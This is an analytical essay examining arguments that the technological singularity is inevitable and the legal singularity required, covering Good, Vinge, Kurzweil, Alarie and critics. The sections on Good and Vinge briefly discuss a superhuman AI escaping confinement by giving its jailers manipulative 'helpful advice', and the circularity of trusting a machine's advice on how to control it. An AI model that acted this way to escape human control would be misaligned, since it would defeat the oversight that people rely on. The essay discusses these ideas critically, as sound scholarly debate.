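# The technological singularity as inevitable and the legal singularity as required: the arguments and the evidence

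## The two claims and what "inevitable" and "required" mean

The technological singularity is a supposed future point after which machines drive change faster than people can understand or control it. The legal singularity is a supposed future state of law in which data and statistical inference have made legal uncertainty obsolete, and anyone can immediately learn how the law applies to what they have done or plan to do. Several well-known futurists call the technological singularity inevitable. A smaller group, mostly law professors and people who build legal software, expect the legal singularity, and some of them argue that the law has to move towards it.

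The two claims come mostly from different people. The British mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 about machines that design better machines. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge brought the word "singularity" into general use for what would follow, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil made it popular. Benjamin Alarie, a law professor at the University of Toronto, coined "legal singularity" in 2016 and expanded the idea into a book, *The Legal Singularity* (2023), with his colleague Abdi Aidid. Alarie also has a commercial stake in the idea, because he runs Blue J, which he co-founded in 2015 to sell software based on predicting legal outcomes. He remains the idea's main advocate, and *Data-Driven Decisions in the Courtroom (with Benjamin Alarie)* (Torres, 2026) introduces him as a leading voice in the debate.

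### Three things called the technological singularity

The mathematician Stan Ulam recalled a conversation in the 1950s in which John von Neumann described accelerating technology as approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Von Neumann did not say what would cause it. Later writers explained the cause in three ways, which Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, distinguished in a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

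One is the intelligence explosion. Intelligence produces technology, so a technology that raises intelligence feeds back on itself, with smarter machines designing still smarter ones. The idea comes from I. J. Good. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* divides this feedback into three loops: AI improving AI software, AI improving chip design, and AI improving chip production. The software loop has the shortest delays because it requires only training a new model, while the production loop requires building new factories.

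Another is a limit on prediction, which Yudkowsky calls the "event horizon" and attributes to Vinge. To predict a chess computer's moves, a person would have to play as well as the computer. By the same reasoning, nobody can predict what minds smarter than any human would do, so forecasts stop when such minds appear. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) describes that moment as "a point where our models must be discarded".

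The remaining use, Kurzweil's, refers to a long acceleration of technology. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) traces this acceleration back to the origin of life. Each stage of evolution, first biological and then technological, uses the previous stage's methods to produce the next stage faster. The singularity is the late part of this acceleration, when change is too fast for people without technical enhancement to follow.

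Yudkowsky observed that the moderate versions of these ideas support one another and the strong versions conflict. Suppose someone predicts the state of the world in 2099 by extending Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of superhuman AI. This assumes that the world after the singularity is predictable, which contradicts the event horizon idea. It also assumes that the pace of progress will not jump when machines take over the research, which contradicts the intelligence explosion idea. Kurzweil openly accepts part of this conflict, since he thinks people can already make meaningful statements about life after the singularity. Evidence for one of the three ideas may therefore not support the others. For example, a century of smoothly falling computing costs is evidence of acceleration, but it doesn't show whether machines can improve their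 own design.

### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

The word "singularity" comes from mathematics, where it means a point at which a quantity becomes infinite or a formula stops working. Whether a growth process has such a point depends on the shape of its curve.

In exponential growth, a quantity x grows at a rate proportional to its size, so dx/dt = kx, where k is a constant. The solution is x(t) = x₀·e^(kt), where x₀ is the starting value. The doubling time is constant, so a quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every eight years reaches 2 in year 8, 4 in year 16 and 8 in year 24. It grows without limit but is finite at every date, and no year on the curve differs in kind from any other. The position of the "knee", where the curve seems to turn upwards, depends on the scale of the graph.

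Hyperbolic growth is faster because the growth rate itself rises with the size of the quantity, as in dx/dt = kx². The solution is x(t) = x₀/(1 − kx₀t), and its denominator reaches zero at a finite date, t = 1/(kx₀). Each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the quantity starts at 1 and first doubles in eight years, it reaches 2 in year 8, 4 in year 12, 8 in year 14 and 16 in year 15. The intervals of 8, 4, 2 and 1 years, continued forever, add up to 16, so the formula gives infinity in year 16. Nothing physical becomes infinite, so the equation must stop describing the world at some time before then.

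Kurzweil explains a mathematical singularity as the result of dividing a constant by a number that approaches zero, but says that the growth rates in his own singularity "remain finite, albeit extraordinarily large". He repeated the point in *The Six Epochs* (2005), the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, where he says that growth will look vertical to unenhanced humans but will still be finite. Even the "double exponential" growth he finds in computing, where the rate of growth itself grows exponentially, has a finite value on every date. Kurzweil therefore uses "singularity" to describe observers losing the ability to keep up.

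An intelligence explosion could be exponential or hyperbolic. Yudkowsky compares it to a nuclear chain reaction, with each improvement setting off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. If every round of improvement takes the same time, growth is exponential. If each round takes a fixed fraction of the time the previous one took, infinitely many rounds fit before a finite date, as in hyperbolic growth. Vinge expected the rounds to shorten, with each generation of machines creating the next "on a still-shorter time scale".

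### What the legal singularity is

Alarie took the name "legal singularity" from Kurzweil's idea. *Multidimensionality of Legal Singularity* (Eliot, 2020) reproduces a passage in which Alarie calls the legal singularity "inspired by and different from the idea of the technological singularity". Alarie wrote that it will arrive when far more data and much better methods of inference "make legal uncertainty obsolete".

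The technological and legal singularities have different causes. Alarie expects the legal singularity to come from more data and better statistical methods, without a machine that redesigns itself. Eliot concludes that the process would be gradual and that Alarie's account does not require superintelligence. Deakin and Markou (2020) note in *From Rule of Law to Legal Singularity* that Alarie does not treat human-level general AI as a necessary condition. Machine intelligence might also grow without any known limit, whereas legal uncertainty cannot fall below zero. But Alarie expects the finished legal system to be "beyond the complete understanding of any person", so the loss of human understanding that defines the technological singularity would also be a side effect of the legal one.

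Accounts of the legal singularity differ on how much legal uncertainty must disappear. Alarie's 2016 article contemplates "complete law", which Weber's critique, *Will the "Legal Singularity" Hollow Out Law's Normative Core?* (2020), interprets as a perfectly predictable legal system. Aidid and Alarie's book is more cautious. It describes "a stable and complete legal order" that can resolve "practically all types of legal uncertainty in real time and on demand", according to the definition reprinted in the law blog Simple Justice's *All Rise For Judge AI* (2024). They call this state functional completeness. *The law is a promising area for AI* reports Alarie's intuition that law will never be fully determinate but can move a long way in that direction. A single case that no system could have predicted would refute perfect predictability but not functional completeness.

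### Three strengths of "inevitable"

In its strongest sense, "inevitable" means certain to happen whatever people do. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order "regardless of what choices we make now". They argue that bans can delay a technology that brings quick and overwhelming advantages but cannot stop it. The essay is about the full automation of human work, which could happen without a singularity. The company Mechanize published the essay, which ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs.

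Vinge took nearly the same position, but only on the condition that the singularity is technically possible: "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will." He was certain that people would not choose to prevent it, arguing that every advance in automation brings so much economic and military advantage that a law against it only ensures that someone else gets there first. But he allowed that the singularity might never come, for example if single neurons compute far more than most researchers believed. In that case, the computers of 1992 might have fallen short of the brain by as much as ten orders of magnitude.

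A weaker meaning of "inevitable" is "certain if research continues". The philosopher David Chalmers allowed for this meaning by defining a defeater as anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. His examples, which Eliot quotes, include a nuclear war that sets technology back and a collective decision to prevent the research. He added that facts about AI alone cannot rule out such events. Someone who uses "inevitable" in this sense can campaign for a ban on the research without contradicting themselves.

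An even weaker sense of "inevitable" is "likely on present trends." Good thought it "more probable than not" that people would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. Vinge made a similar claim when he wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

Authors often draw conclusions that are stronger than their evidence. Kurzweil's evidence consists of trends, but he presents the acceleration as a law of evolutionary processes. The Christian Science Monitor's *Mapping the pace of artificial intelligence*, a review of one of his earlier books, reports that he describes the construction of artificial humans as inevitable. According to The New Republic's *The Prophet*, he is even more confident in his 2024 book, where he predicts that people will have extended their minds many millions of times over by 2045. Alarie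 makes a similar jump. Current trends make him confident that the century will bring more data and better inference, but he then writes that the doubters will be right "until they are, inevitably, demonstrated empirically to be incorrect". Both conclusions require the further premise that nobody will remove the causes of the trend and that these causes will carry it all the way to the end-point.

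A lasting worldwide ban would refute Barnett and his colleagues but not the conditional claim, which a long stall in well-funded research would weaken. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that prominent disputes about the future of AI are fundamentally philosophical disagreements about the history and future of technological change, more than disagreements about the technology. That description best fits the strongest sense of "inevitable", since a claim about what humanity will do regardless of its choices is a theory of history.

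### Three senses of "required"

"Required" can simply mean that something is a predicted consequence. Alarie (2016), in *The Path of the Law*, predicts that tax law, and eventually all law, will gradually become completely specified. This prediction does not depend on anyone wanting the outcome. On his website, Alarie still describes the thesis in causal terms, saying that growing AI capability "drives toward predictable, accessible, consistent legal outcomes".

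People may also call a legal change required because they think keeping order or control depends on it. Deakin and Markou, who reject the idea, describe an emerging orthodoxy that law, politics and the economy must "adapt or die" in the face of digital government. Simon Chesterman's *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) considers a more extreme case, arguing that superintelligent machines would make it necessary to ask whether human law itself could survive their appearance. Such a requirement is conditional: if people want human law to keep its authority, they must change it. The goal still needs a defence, and so does the claim that no smaller change would achieve it.

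The third sense is moral. Legal help costs too much, courts are slow, and like cases end differently. If AI can cure these faults, it is wrong for lawmakers to leave them in place. Unlike a prediction, this duty can hold even if nobody acts on it. In *Superjustice* (Oxford University Press, 2026), Samuel Becher, a law professor in Wellington, and Alarie start from such failings, and the publisher's summary describes today's legal systems as "failing at an unprecedented scale". The American legal scholar Eugene Volokh, whom Deakin and Markou quote, makes a similar claim about judges: if a system reliably produces opinions that people regard as sound, "we should accept it".

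*The Legal Singularity*, by Aidid and Alarie, mixes these senses. It forecasts that the legal singularity will transform legal systems over the coming decades, and it also argues that this would make law more just. Markou's *Engineered Autopoiesis* (2026), the most recent detailed critique, reads the book as "an institutional design programme, not a prediction". In Markou's reconstruction, the book first claims that uncertainty causes injustice, then judges that removing uncertainty is good, and finally claims that machine learning can remove it. Markou also reports an aim that belongs with order and control, which is for law to become a means of alignment, or ensuring that AI systems act as the people responsible for them intend.

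### The combined argument

Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, comes close to arguing that the legal singularity is required if the technological singularity is inevitable. He writes that AI agents, programs that pursue goals with little or no supervision, will become subjects of law, then users of contracts and courts, and finally makers and enforcers of rules, and that superintelligence "will transform the legal order as we know it". But he treats superintelligence as a possibility worth preparing for, grants that there are strong reasons to doubt that it is feasible or desirable, and expects humans and machines to reshape law together. He does not argue that law must become complete. The argument below is therefore a reconstruction from claims that different authors make separately.

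1. Machines will become better than humans at designing intelligent machines.
2. Once they do, machine intelligence will grow until it outruns human understanding or control.
3. Nothing that people can do will permanently prevent this.
4. Law that relies on open-ended standards, human judges and decisions after the event cannot govern machines of that kind.
5. Only a functionally complete legal order, which answers practically every legal question immediately, could govern them.
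6. Law must continue to govern whatever acts with great power in society.
7. Therefore the legal singularity is required.

Premises 1 and 2 come from Good and Vinge. Premise 3 uses "inevitable" in its strongest sense, as Vinge and Barnett and his colleagues do; a defender who prefers the conditional sense would add "if research continues" to both the premise and the conclusion. Premise 4 asserts what Chesterman leaves as an open question. The end-state in premise 5, functional completeness, comes from Aidid and Alarie, who defend it mainly as a cure for the law's present injustices. Premise 6 states the goal of keeping control, so "required" in the conclusion means necessary for that goal. Anyone who holds that people also have a duty to pursue the goal can read the conclusion as a moral claim.

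## The argument from machines that design machines, 1958 to 1993

Accounts of the technological singularity often start with Ulam's (1958) obituary of John von Neumann, *John von Neumann 1903-1957*. Ulam, a friend of twenty-five years, recalls von Neumann's fear that people might stop valuing abstract science and quotes him directly: "entirely different things may occupy the human mind in the future." The next sentence, in Ulam's own words, describes an approaching singularity beyond which human affairs could not continue as before. It does not mention computers or intelligence, although Ulam discusses von Neumann's work on computing elsewhere in the obituary.

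Later writers added intelligent machines to von Neumann's idea. Eliot quoted his sentence and explained it as the idea that computers might match or surpass human intelligence. Vinge read it more carefully and thought that von Neumann still had "normal progress" in mind.

Von Neumann's writing supports Vinge's reading. In *Can We Survive Technology?*, von Neumann (1955) argued that human reaction times and habits fix how long most activities take, so faster technology had mostly enlarged the area each activity affects. That expansion was now reaching the limits of the earth's size. He thought this had already caused a crisis, visible since the 1940s, that by 1980 would probably go far beyond anything seen earlier, and he wrote that "nobody can say" how it would end. He attributed the crisis to geography and political organisation. A machine that thinks faster than people would remove the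 human time scale his argument relies on.

Ulam also recorded that most of von Neumann's guesses about the approach and course of the Second World War were right, but that after the war he thought another calamity extremely likely and almost immediate, and it did not come. His remark about a singularity is therefore weak evidence that one is coming. It supplied the word and an impression of acceleration, but no mechanism by which a singularity would happen.

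### Good's three sentences

The mechanism came from people who worked on early computers. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) cites a 1951 remark by Alan Turing that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and dates I. J. Good's first description of an intelligence explosion to 1959. The version usually quoted is from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), which is mainly about how an artificial brain might store memories and meanings. The argument about the explosion takes up three sentences.

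The opening sentence defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". A program that beats every human at chess does not meet this standard, because the machine must beat the best human at every intellectual task. Much of the argument depends on this definition, because it gives the machine superhuman skill at designing machines, but the definition doesn't show that anyone can build such a machine.

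In the next sentence, Good assumes that designing machines is an intellectual activity and infers that the machine "could design even better machines". The assumption is plausible for drawing up a design, but less so for the rest of the work. Good expected researchers to find the right settings for an artificial brain by "speculation, theory, and experiment", and experiments take time however clever the experimenter is. The inference is sound for one step, because a machine that is a better designer than the people who designed it should be able to improve on their work, unless that work is already as good as possible.

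Good then concludes that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind. Humans would already be far behind by definition, but the explosion is a new claim that does not follow from the preceding ones.

Good's "unquestionably" applies only to what would happen once an ultraintelligent machine existed, and he was much less sure that one would be built. The computer pioneer B. V. Bowden had said on television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since people can make human brains in the usual way. Good replied that it was "fairly probable" that anyone who could build such a machine could get ultraintelligence "at double the cost", but he did not explain the figure.

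### The missing premise

Machines that design better machines need not produce an intelligence explosion. Suppose the first machine scores 100 for design ability and its successor scores 110, but each later generation gains only half as much as the one before. The next scores are 115, 117.5 and 118.75, and no machine reaches 120 even though each designs a better one. Or suppose every generation gains ten points, but each takes twice as long to design as the last because the easy improvements come first. If the first redesign takes one year, the fifth takes sixteen, so progress continues but keeps slowing down.

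To rule out both cases, Good needs a premise about the returns to research effort, namely that each gain in design ability leads to further gains quickly enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding them. Without this premise his paragraph is not a proof, though Gizmodo called it "a simple and elegant proof". Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* starts from Good's paragraph and treats the question as one about "cognitive reinvestment", or how much extra intelligence a mind gets by using its intelligence to improve itself. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, quote Good's "unquestionably" and reply that there may be no explosion if ideas become harder to find or if some other input limits the research.

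Good had come close to the problem three years earlier in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962). He imagined researchers building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then one equal to a human baby at many times the expense, and then one equal to the baby Newton for a small percentage more. They would teach this last machine how it worked and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Good wrote that an "explosive development in science" would "unquestionably" follow. In a note, he defined "explosive" as "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science". This is a weaker claim than endless acceleration, because a very fast burst of progress could still end.

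The 1962 article also considers reasons why progress might stop. Good accepted that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he thought it "odds on" that it did not. If it did, he put his hopes in specially bred human geniuses. In another note, he wondered whether a brain with too many neurons would face "insuperable problems of organisation", as oversized businesses do, but he preferred other explanations of why people are not cleverer. In a comment at the end of the article, an editor suggested that some scientific problems might be so hard that even an excellent artificial intelligence would make little progress on them for a very long time. The editor's example was psychical research, but the point applies equally to designing a better mind, and Good did not answer it in his 1965 paragraph.

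### Docility and survival

In his third sentence, Good calls the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". This condition applies only to whether people could then safely leave inventing to machines. Good expects the intelligence explosion whether or not the machine is docile.

The proviso is also circular, because people would have to trust the machine's advice on how to control it before they had any other way of knowing it was under control. Good's earlier article proposed a single machine under United Nations control. But he also expected that if America and Russia each built one, the two machines would "presumably decide to connect themselves together", which leaves the most important decision to the machines.

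People who quote Good often leave out the proviso. Eliot and the organism.earth web page *All quotes from Irving John Good's* both end the quotation at "ever make". The shortened quotation makes Good seem to promise that the machine will serve people, when he only said what would follow if it did.

The paper opens with the claim that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." This would make the machine required for survival, not inevitable. Good gives only brief reasons for the claim. He thinks the machine would give humanity "a good chance of surviving indefinitely", and might solve the problems it causes as well as older ones. To suggest its value, he takes an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes was worth at least £100 billion to the world and multiplies it by a million. But he adds that "the sign is uncertain", meaning that the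 machine could do harm on the same scale, and he says that the human race might become redundant. He doesn't compare the risks of building the machine early with the risks of waiting, which he would have to do to show that survival depends on building it early.

### Vinge's routes, dates and horizon

Vinge presented his essay in March 1993 at a symposium that NASA helped sponsor. He adopted Good's idea of an intelligence explosion and added several ways it could happen, a range of dates for it, a limit on prediction, and an argument that nobody could stop it.

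He described four routes to superhuman intelligence:

- Computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- A large computer network, together with its users, might "wake up" as a single superhuman mind.
- The connection between people and computers might become so close that the users themselves count as superhuman.
- Biologists might improve the human brain.

Good's argument requires a machine, whereas Vinge's requires only some greater-than-human intelligence. Vinge thought that improving people's abilities with computers was probably much easier than building a mind from nothing, because people already have the parts that are hardest to develop. He had hoped this route would also be clearly safer, but concluded that it might not be. One of his reviewers warned that it could create "a rather sinister elite".

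Vinge treated the number of routes as a further reason for confidence. Extra routes add confidence only to the extent that one can succeed where another fails, and he acknowledged that the first three all depend heavily on better computer hardware. On the AI route, he wrote that if people can build a machine equal to a human, there is "little doubt" that they can build a more intelligent one shortly afterwards. Good defended this same step only with his guess about double the cost, and Vinge gives no argument for it either.

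Vinge based his dates largely on the steady improvement of hardware. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been promising results within thirty years for the past thirty years, so Vinge committed himself to a specific period, 2005 to 2030, which has not yet ended. But a hardware trend can at best show when computers will be powerful enough. Vinge expected the software to involve "lots of false starts" and to arrive only after hardware had gone well beyond the power of the brain. His latest date therefore depends on how long the software would take, which he did not estimate.

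To explain why progress would speed up, he compared three ways of solving problems. Natural selection tests each solution in the world, and many creatures die in the process. People can simulate what would happen in their heads, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Superhuman minds would run these simulations faster still, and would use them to create even more intelligent minds.

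Vinge admitted that he had "only analogies" for what would happen next, and another passage in the essay weakens this analogy. He distinguishes "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind running at high speed, from "strong superhumanity", a better kind of mind. He asks whether a dog's mind would reach any human insight if it ran fast enough to live through a thousand years, and he clearly doubts it. If speed alone does not produce insight, faster simulation alone does not guarantee better designs for minds.

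His evidence for a limit on prediction came partly from his own trade, science fiction. Writers who tried to work out what technology would do had begun to find "an opaque wall across the future". They could once place unimaginable civilisations millions of years ahead, but now their careful extrapolations led to the unknowable within decades. This shows that writers found it hard to imagine minds greater than their own, but it is not evidence that such minds are coming.

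### The competition argument

Unlike Good, Vinge argued that people would be unable to stop, because each advance in automation is too valuable for a ban to keep everyone from pursuing it. If a series of such advances leads to superhuman intelligence, people will reach it simply by wanting each next advance, even if no one wants the singularity and every government is in "deadly fear" of it.

These premises are about people, companies and states, while Good's are about machines, so either argument could fail while the other succeeds. Machines might be capable of explosive self-improvement that people manage to prevent, or every country might race to build them and find that improvements dwindle after the first few generations. Evidence about the returns to AI research therefore does not show that a ban would fail, nor does competition between countries show that an explosion would follow.

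Vinge again appealed to competition when he argued against the hope of controlling a superhuman mind. The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed confining such machines physically or building rules into them. Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked up by jailers who think a million times more slowly than they do. Such a prisoner would eventually think of "helpful advice" for the jailers that would also lead to the prisoner's freedom. Vinge also argued that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less capable, so competitors would prefer the more dangerous versions. If he is right, competition would also discourage people from building Good's docile machine.

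The only bans Vinge mentions are fictional, including the one in Frank Herbert's novel *Dune*, and he does not test his claim against any real attempt to restrain a technology. He calls the arrival of superhuman intelligence inevitable but does not think competition fully determines its form. He compares the singularity to an avalanche, in which a small push at the start can affect what follows, and writes that people have "the freedom to establish initial conditions".

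### Metaphor, certainty and prediction

Physicists use the mathematical term "singularity" for places where a theory's equations break down, as those of general relativity do inside a black hole. They usually take the breakdown as a sign that the theory is incomplete. Vinge also describes a point at which people must discard their models, but he adds that "a new reality rules" there. A model can fail because human knowledge is limited, so its failure does not show that the world itself has changed.

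The metaphor also makes the argument sound more precise than it is. Vinge has no equation whose values become infinite, and even the "exponential runaway" he describes would stay finite. The science fiction writer Bruce Sterling took up the comparison with physics in a 2004 lecture, "Your Future as a Black Hole". According to the Long Now Foundation's *The Singularity* (2004), he treated the idea both as a real threat and as a "fond fantasy worth cruel dismemberment".

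Vinge's certainty also grows as the essay goes on. When he introduces the competition argument, he says that the singularity will happen if it can. Later he drops this condition and says he has argued that its coming is "an inevitable consequence" of human competitiveness and the possibilities of technology. In the abstract, he also states unconditionally that the human era will end shortly after the means to create superhuman intelligence exist.

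Vinge's predictions are also in tension with the limit he places on prediction. If people cannot foresee what superhuman minds will do, they cannot know that those minds will choose to build successors. The claim that progress will keep accelerating is therefore a forecast about the period that Vinge calls unforeseeable. Another such forecast is that people could live as long as the universe allows. Long Now Foundation's *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?* (2007), a summary of one of his talks, reports that he expected AIs to keep humans around as a backup. He answered "About four hours" when someone asked how long machines would be clever enough to exterminate people but not yet wise enough to spare them.

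A defender could reply that people can predict a strong chess player's victory without predicting the moves. That prediction is possible because the rules define winning and the player is trying to win, but there is no similar basis for predicting what a superhuman mind would try to do. Vinge could again appeal to competition and say that minds that improve themselves will overtake those that do not. But he would then be relying on a model that still works after the singularity, so people would not have to discard all their models.

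### Vinge's doubts

Vinge's 1993 doubt about the computing power of single neurons drew on a workshop that the supercomputer company Thinking Machines held in August 1992 on how to build a machine that thinks. Vinge reports that most participants expected computers to match the human brain's power in ten to forty years, while a minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of it. Another minority suspected that neurons are far more powerful than generally believed. If they were right, Vinge expected hardware progress to level off in the early 2000s, because engineers would be unable to automate the increasingly complex work of designing chips. The world would then have very powerful computers but no runaway growth in intelligence. Good's argument overlooks diminishing returns of this kind.

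Vinge developed these doubts in later talks. In *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005* (Vinge 2005), he presented the singularity as one of several scenarios, the one he had been "peddling for a long time". In another scenario, some types of hardware stop improving while others probably continue, and programming comes down to searching through old software or rewriting what already exists. In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (Vinge 2007), he worked out a future he called the "Age of Failed Dreams", though he still regarded the singularity as "the most likely non-catastrophic outcome". The Long Now Foundation summary omits the qualification "non-catastrophic", which matters because he thought many catastrophes were plausible.

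In the Age of Failed Dreams, nobody works out how to write the software. Ever larger projects fail, and customers lose interest in faster chips that they cannot use. Manufacturers slow down, so Moore's law ends before it reaches any physical barrier, and the research behind new chips stagnates. By 2040, elderly enthusiasts in care homes are asking where the singularity is. Vinge listed these symptoms so that people could recognise such a future, and one of them was that writing software would remain a job for software engineers. Cunningham and colleagues report signs that AI systems are speeding up AI research, which count against this scenario but do not show that an explosion will follow.

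The scenario also reveals a weakness in the competition argument. Competitors pursue the next advance because it benefits them. If better hardware stops bringing any benefit, they will stop paying for it, even without a government ban. The competition argument is about human behaviour, but it depends on the technical assumption that each step towards superhuman intelligence will be worth taking.

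Vinge then described three ways history might continue without a singularity. In the "Golden Age", population falls gently and everyone reaches a high standard of living. In "A Return to MADness", environmental stress drives countries back to nuclear confrontation, and one "bad afternoon" ruins civilisation. In the "Wheel of Time", which he found much more plausible than the Golden Age, civilisation repeatedly collapses and recovers.

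The nuclear scenario is a defeater in Chalmers's sense, and it arises from the same military rivalry that Vinge had earlier expected to drive progress. If countries destroyed one another before they built a superhuman mind, the singularity would not happen even though it was technically possible. Vinge's 1993 claim that the singularity will happen if it can therefore holds only if civilisation survives the competition.

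## Kurzweil's growth curves and the record of dated forecasts, 1999 to 2026

Good and Vinge reasoned about what clever machines would be able to do, while Ray Kurzweil worked from historical data. He plotted a century of computing and several billion years of evolution, and concluded that progress speeds up regularly enough to put dates on future inventions. His books *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) contain a great many forecasts, and many of the dates have passed.

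### The law of accelerating returns

A single method of making something usually improves slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as it nears its limits, so a graph of its performance looks like a stretched S. Kurzweil accepted in 2001 that Moore's law was an S-curve, and expected it to end by 2019. His own law holds that when one method reaches its limits, engineers move to a successor with its own S-curve, so performance across the whole sequence keeps growing exponentially. He counted five such methods in computing: electromechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes, single transistors and integrated circuits. He expected the sixth to be three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made from carbon nanotubes.

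Critics often compare exponential trends to rabbits in Australia, which multiply until they run out of food. Kurzweil replied that the resources behind innovation are much harder to exhaust, because each generation of technology provides better tools, and human ingenuity and changing markets provide new things to try. He agreed that physics limits the amount of computing that matter and energy can support, but thought nobody would come near that limit this century.

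His 2001 essay turns the argument into a small model. Let V be the computing power that a fixed sum buys, and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumes that V is proportional to W and that every calculation adds to W, so dW/dt = kW, which gives ordinary exponential growth. He then lets spending on computing grow exponentially as well, so that dW/dt = k·e^(at)·W. The solution is W = W₀·exp[(k/a)(e^(at) − 1)], which is his double exponential. (The formula he prints works out as an exponential of t², which grows more slowly, but his assumptions do lead to the result he describes.)

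The model assumes that a calculation adds as much to knowledge when the field is old as when it is young. Good left out this premise about returns, and Kurzweil builds it into his equations without arguing for it. If instead, with steady spending, knowledge grows at a rate proportional to the square root of existing knowledge, so that dW/dt = k√W, then W rises only as the square of time, and each doubling takes longer than the last.

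Kurzweil also made a broader claim, that the overall rate of technical progress doubles every decade. Ten doublings multiply the rate by 1,024, which is why he expected the twenty-first century to produce about a thousand times as much progress as the twentieth. By the same reckoning, the years from 2000 to 2021 should have produced twice as much progress as the whole twentieth century. The claim can't be checked, because nobody has a unit for measuring progress.

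The 2024 book keeps the law and the main dates. In it, according to The New Republic's *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right*, Kurzweil writes that "we are finally getting to the steep part" of a fifty-year-old trend. He had already placed the world at the start of the steep part in 2005. Where the steep part starts depends on the scale of the graph, so he could have written the same sentence in any decade.

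### Computing power per dollar

Kurzweil's better evidence comes from 49 well-known calculators and computers, starting with the machines that processed the 1890 American census. For each, he calculated how many instructions per second $1,000 would buy, adjusted for inflation. On a graph where exponential growth makes a straight line, the points curved upwards. Computing power per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by about 2000.

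Kurzweil fitted a formula to these points and extended it. By this formula, $1,000 should buy 10^(6 × 3.4^((y−1900)/100) − 11) calculations per second in year y. The doubling time is about four years in 1900, fourteen months in 2000 and eight months in 2049.

The long trend in computing is real, and it continued through several changes of technology, as Kurzweil's law requires. The Alignment Forum's *Technological forecasting* notes that many other technologies show similar trends in Béla Nagy's database of performance curves, perhaps the most systematic collection. But examples that fit a law don't establish it, and *Review of Kurzweil, The Singularity Is Near* argues that many technologies have broken Kurzweil's and that he leaves them out.

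In *The Singularity Myth*, the physicist Theodore Modis (2006) pointed out that Kurzweil offers high correlation coefficients as proof that his curves fit, even though two straight lines with completely different slopes correlate perfectly. Modis also thought the double exponential resulted from Kurzweil's dividing processor performance by processor cost. Each follows its own S-curve, and the ratio of two S-curves can accelerate for a while and then grow more slowly than a simple exponential.

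Data from after 2001 support Modis on this point, showing exponential growth in computing power per dollar but no acceleration in the growth rate. In 2022 Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu of the research group Epoch compared 470 graphics processors released between 2006 and 2021, and found that computing power per dollar doubled about every two and a half years. That is roughly a 70-fold improvement in fifteen years, whereas Kurzweil's formula gives about 26,000-fold. Their figure leaves out the gains from low-precision arithmetic, which AI chips use heavily, but those gains are far too small to close the gap.

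The speed of individual chips stalled even earlier. In a comment beneath *Singularity review repost* (2012), John Mashey observed that Intel's processors reached about 3 gigahertz in 2002, and that doubling every two years would have taken them to 90 or 100 by 2012. Speeds stayed near 3 gigahertz, and manufacturers instead put several processors on each chip. This helps only with work that programmers can split into parallel parts, such as graphics and neural network training.

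### The milestone chart

Kurzweil's other evidence is a chart of milestones from the origin of life to the World Wide Web. *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005) plots how long ago each event happened against the time until the next one. With logarithmic scales on both axes, the points fall close to a straight line. Anticipating the objection that he had chosen events to fit the trend, Kurzweil combined fifteen lists from sources such as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan, and all of the lists show the same acceleration.

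The lists are less independent than they look. Modis, who had collected them for two of his articles, described their faults. One of the original fourteen was his own set of guesses, and another reached him without dates, which he supplied under the influence of the other twelve. One came from a biology professor's class assignment on the internet. Only Sagan's gave dates for the whole period. Kurzweil's fifteenth list was the average Modis had calculated from thirteen of the others.

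Even independent lists could share a bias, because people remember recent history in more detail. Kurzweil's own examples show how this affects the chart. Life appeared about four billion years ago, and he puts the next milestone, cells, two billion years later. The personal computer appeared about 29 years before his 2005 book, and the Web followed 14 years later. In both cases the next event falls roughly halfway between the previous one and 2005. If the pattern continued, the milestone after the Web would have come around 1998, the next around 2001, and infinitely many more by 2005.

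If each event falls halfway between the previous one and the present, the events form a straight line on this kind of chart, whatever year it is drawn. A historian in 1900 who listed recent inventions in finer detail than ancient ones would have found a line pointing at 1900. Kevin Kelly, a founder of *Wired* magazine, criticized Kurzweil in "The Singularity Is Always Near". Kurzweil (2006) replied in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'* that he meant an event horizon, which is hard to see past, and not a point of infinity. This reply addresses the infinite number of milestones but does not explain why the line should point at the year in which it was drawn.

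The line also has the wrong shape for Kurzweil's law, since gaps that shrink in proportion to the time remaining are a mark of hyperbolic growth. Korotayev, in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, fitted a hyperbolic function to Kurzweil's series and found that it reaches infinity near 2029. He expects acceleration to give way to slowing around then, so the same points can support the opposite forecast.

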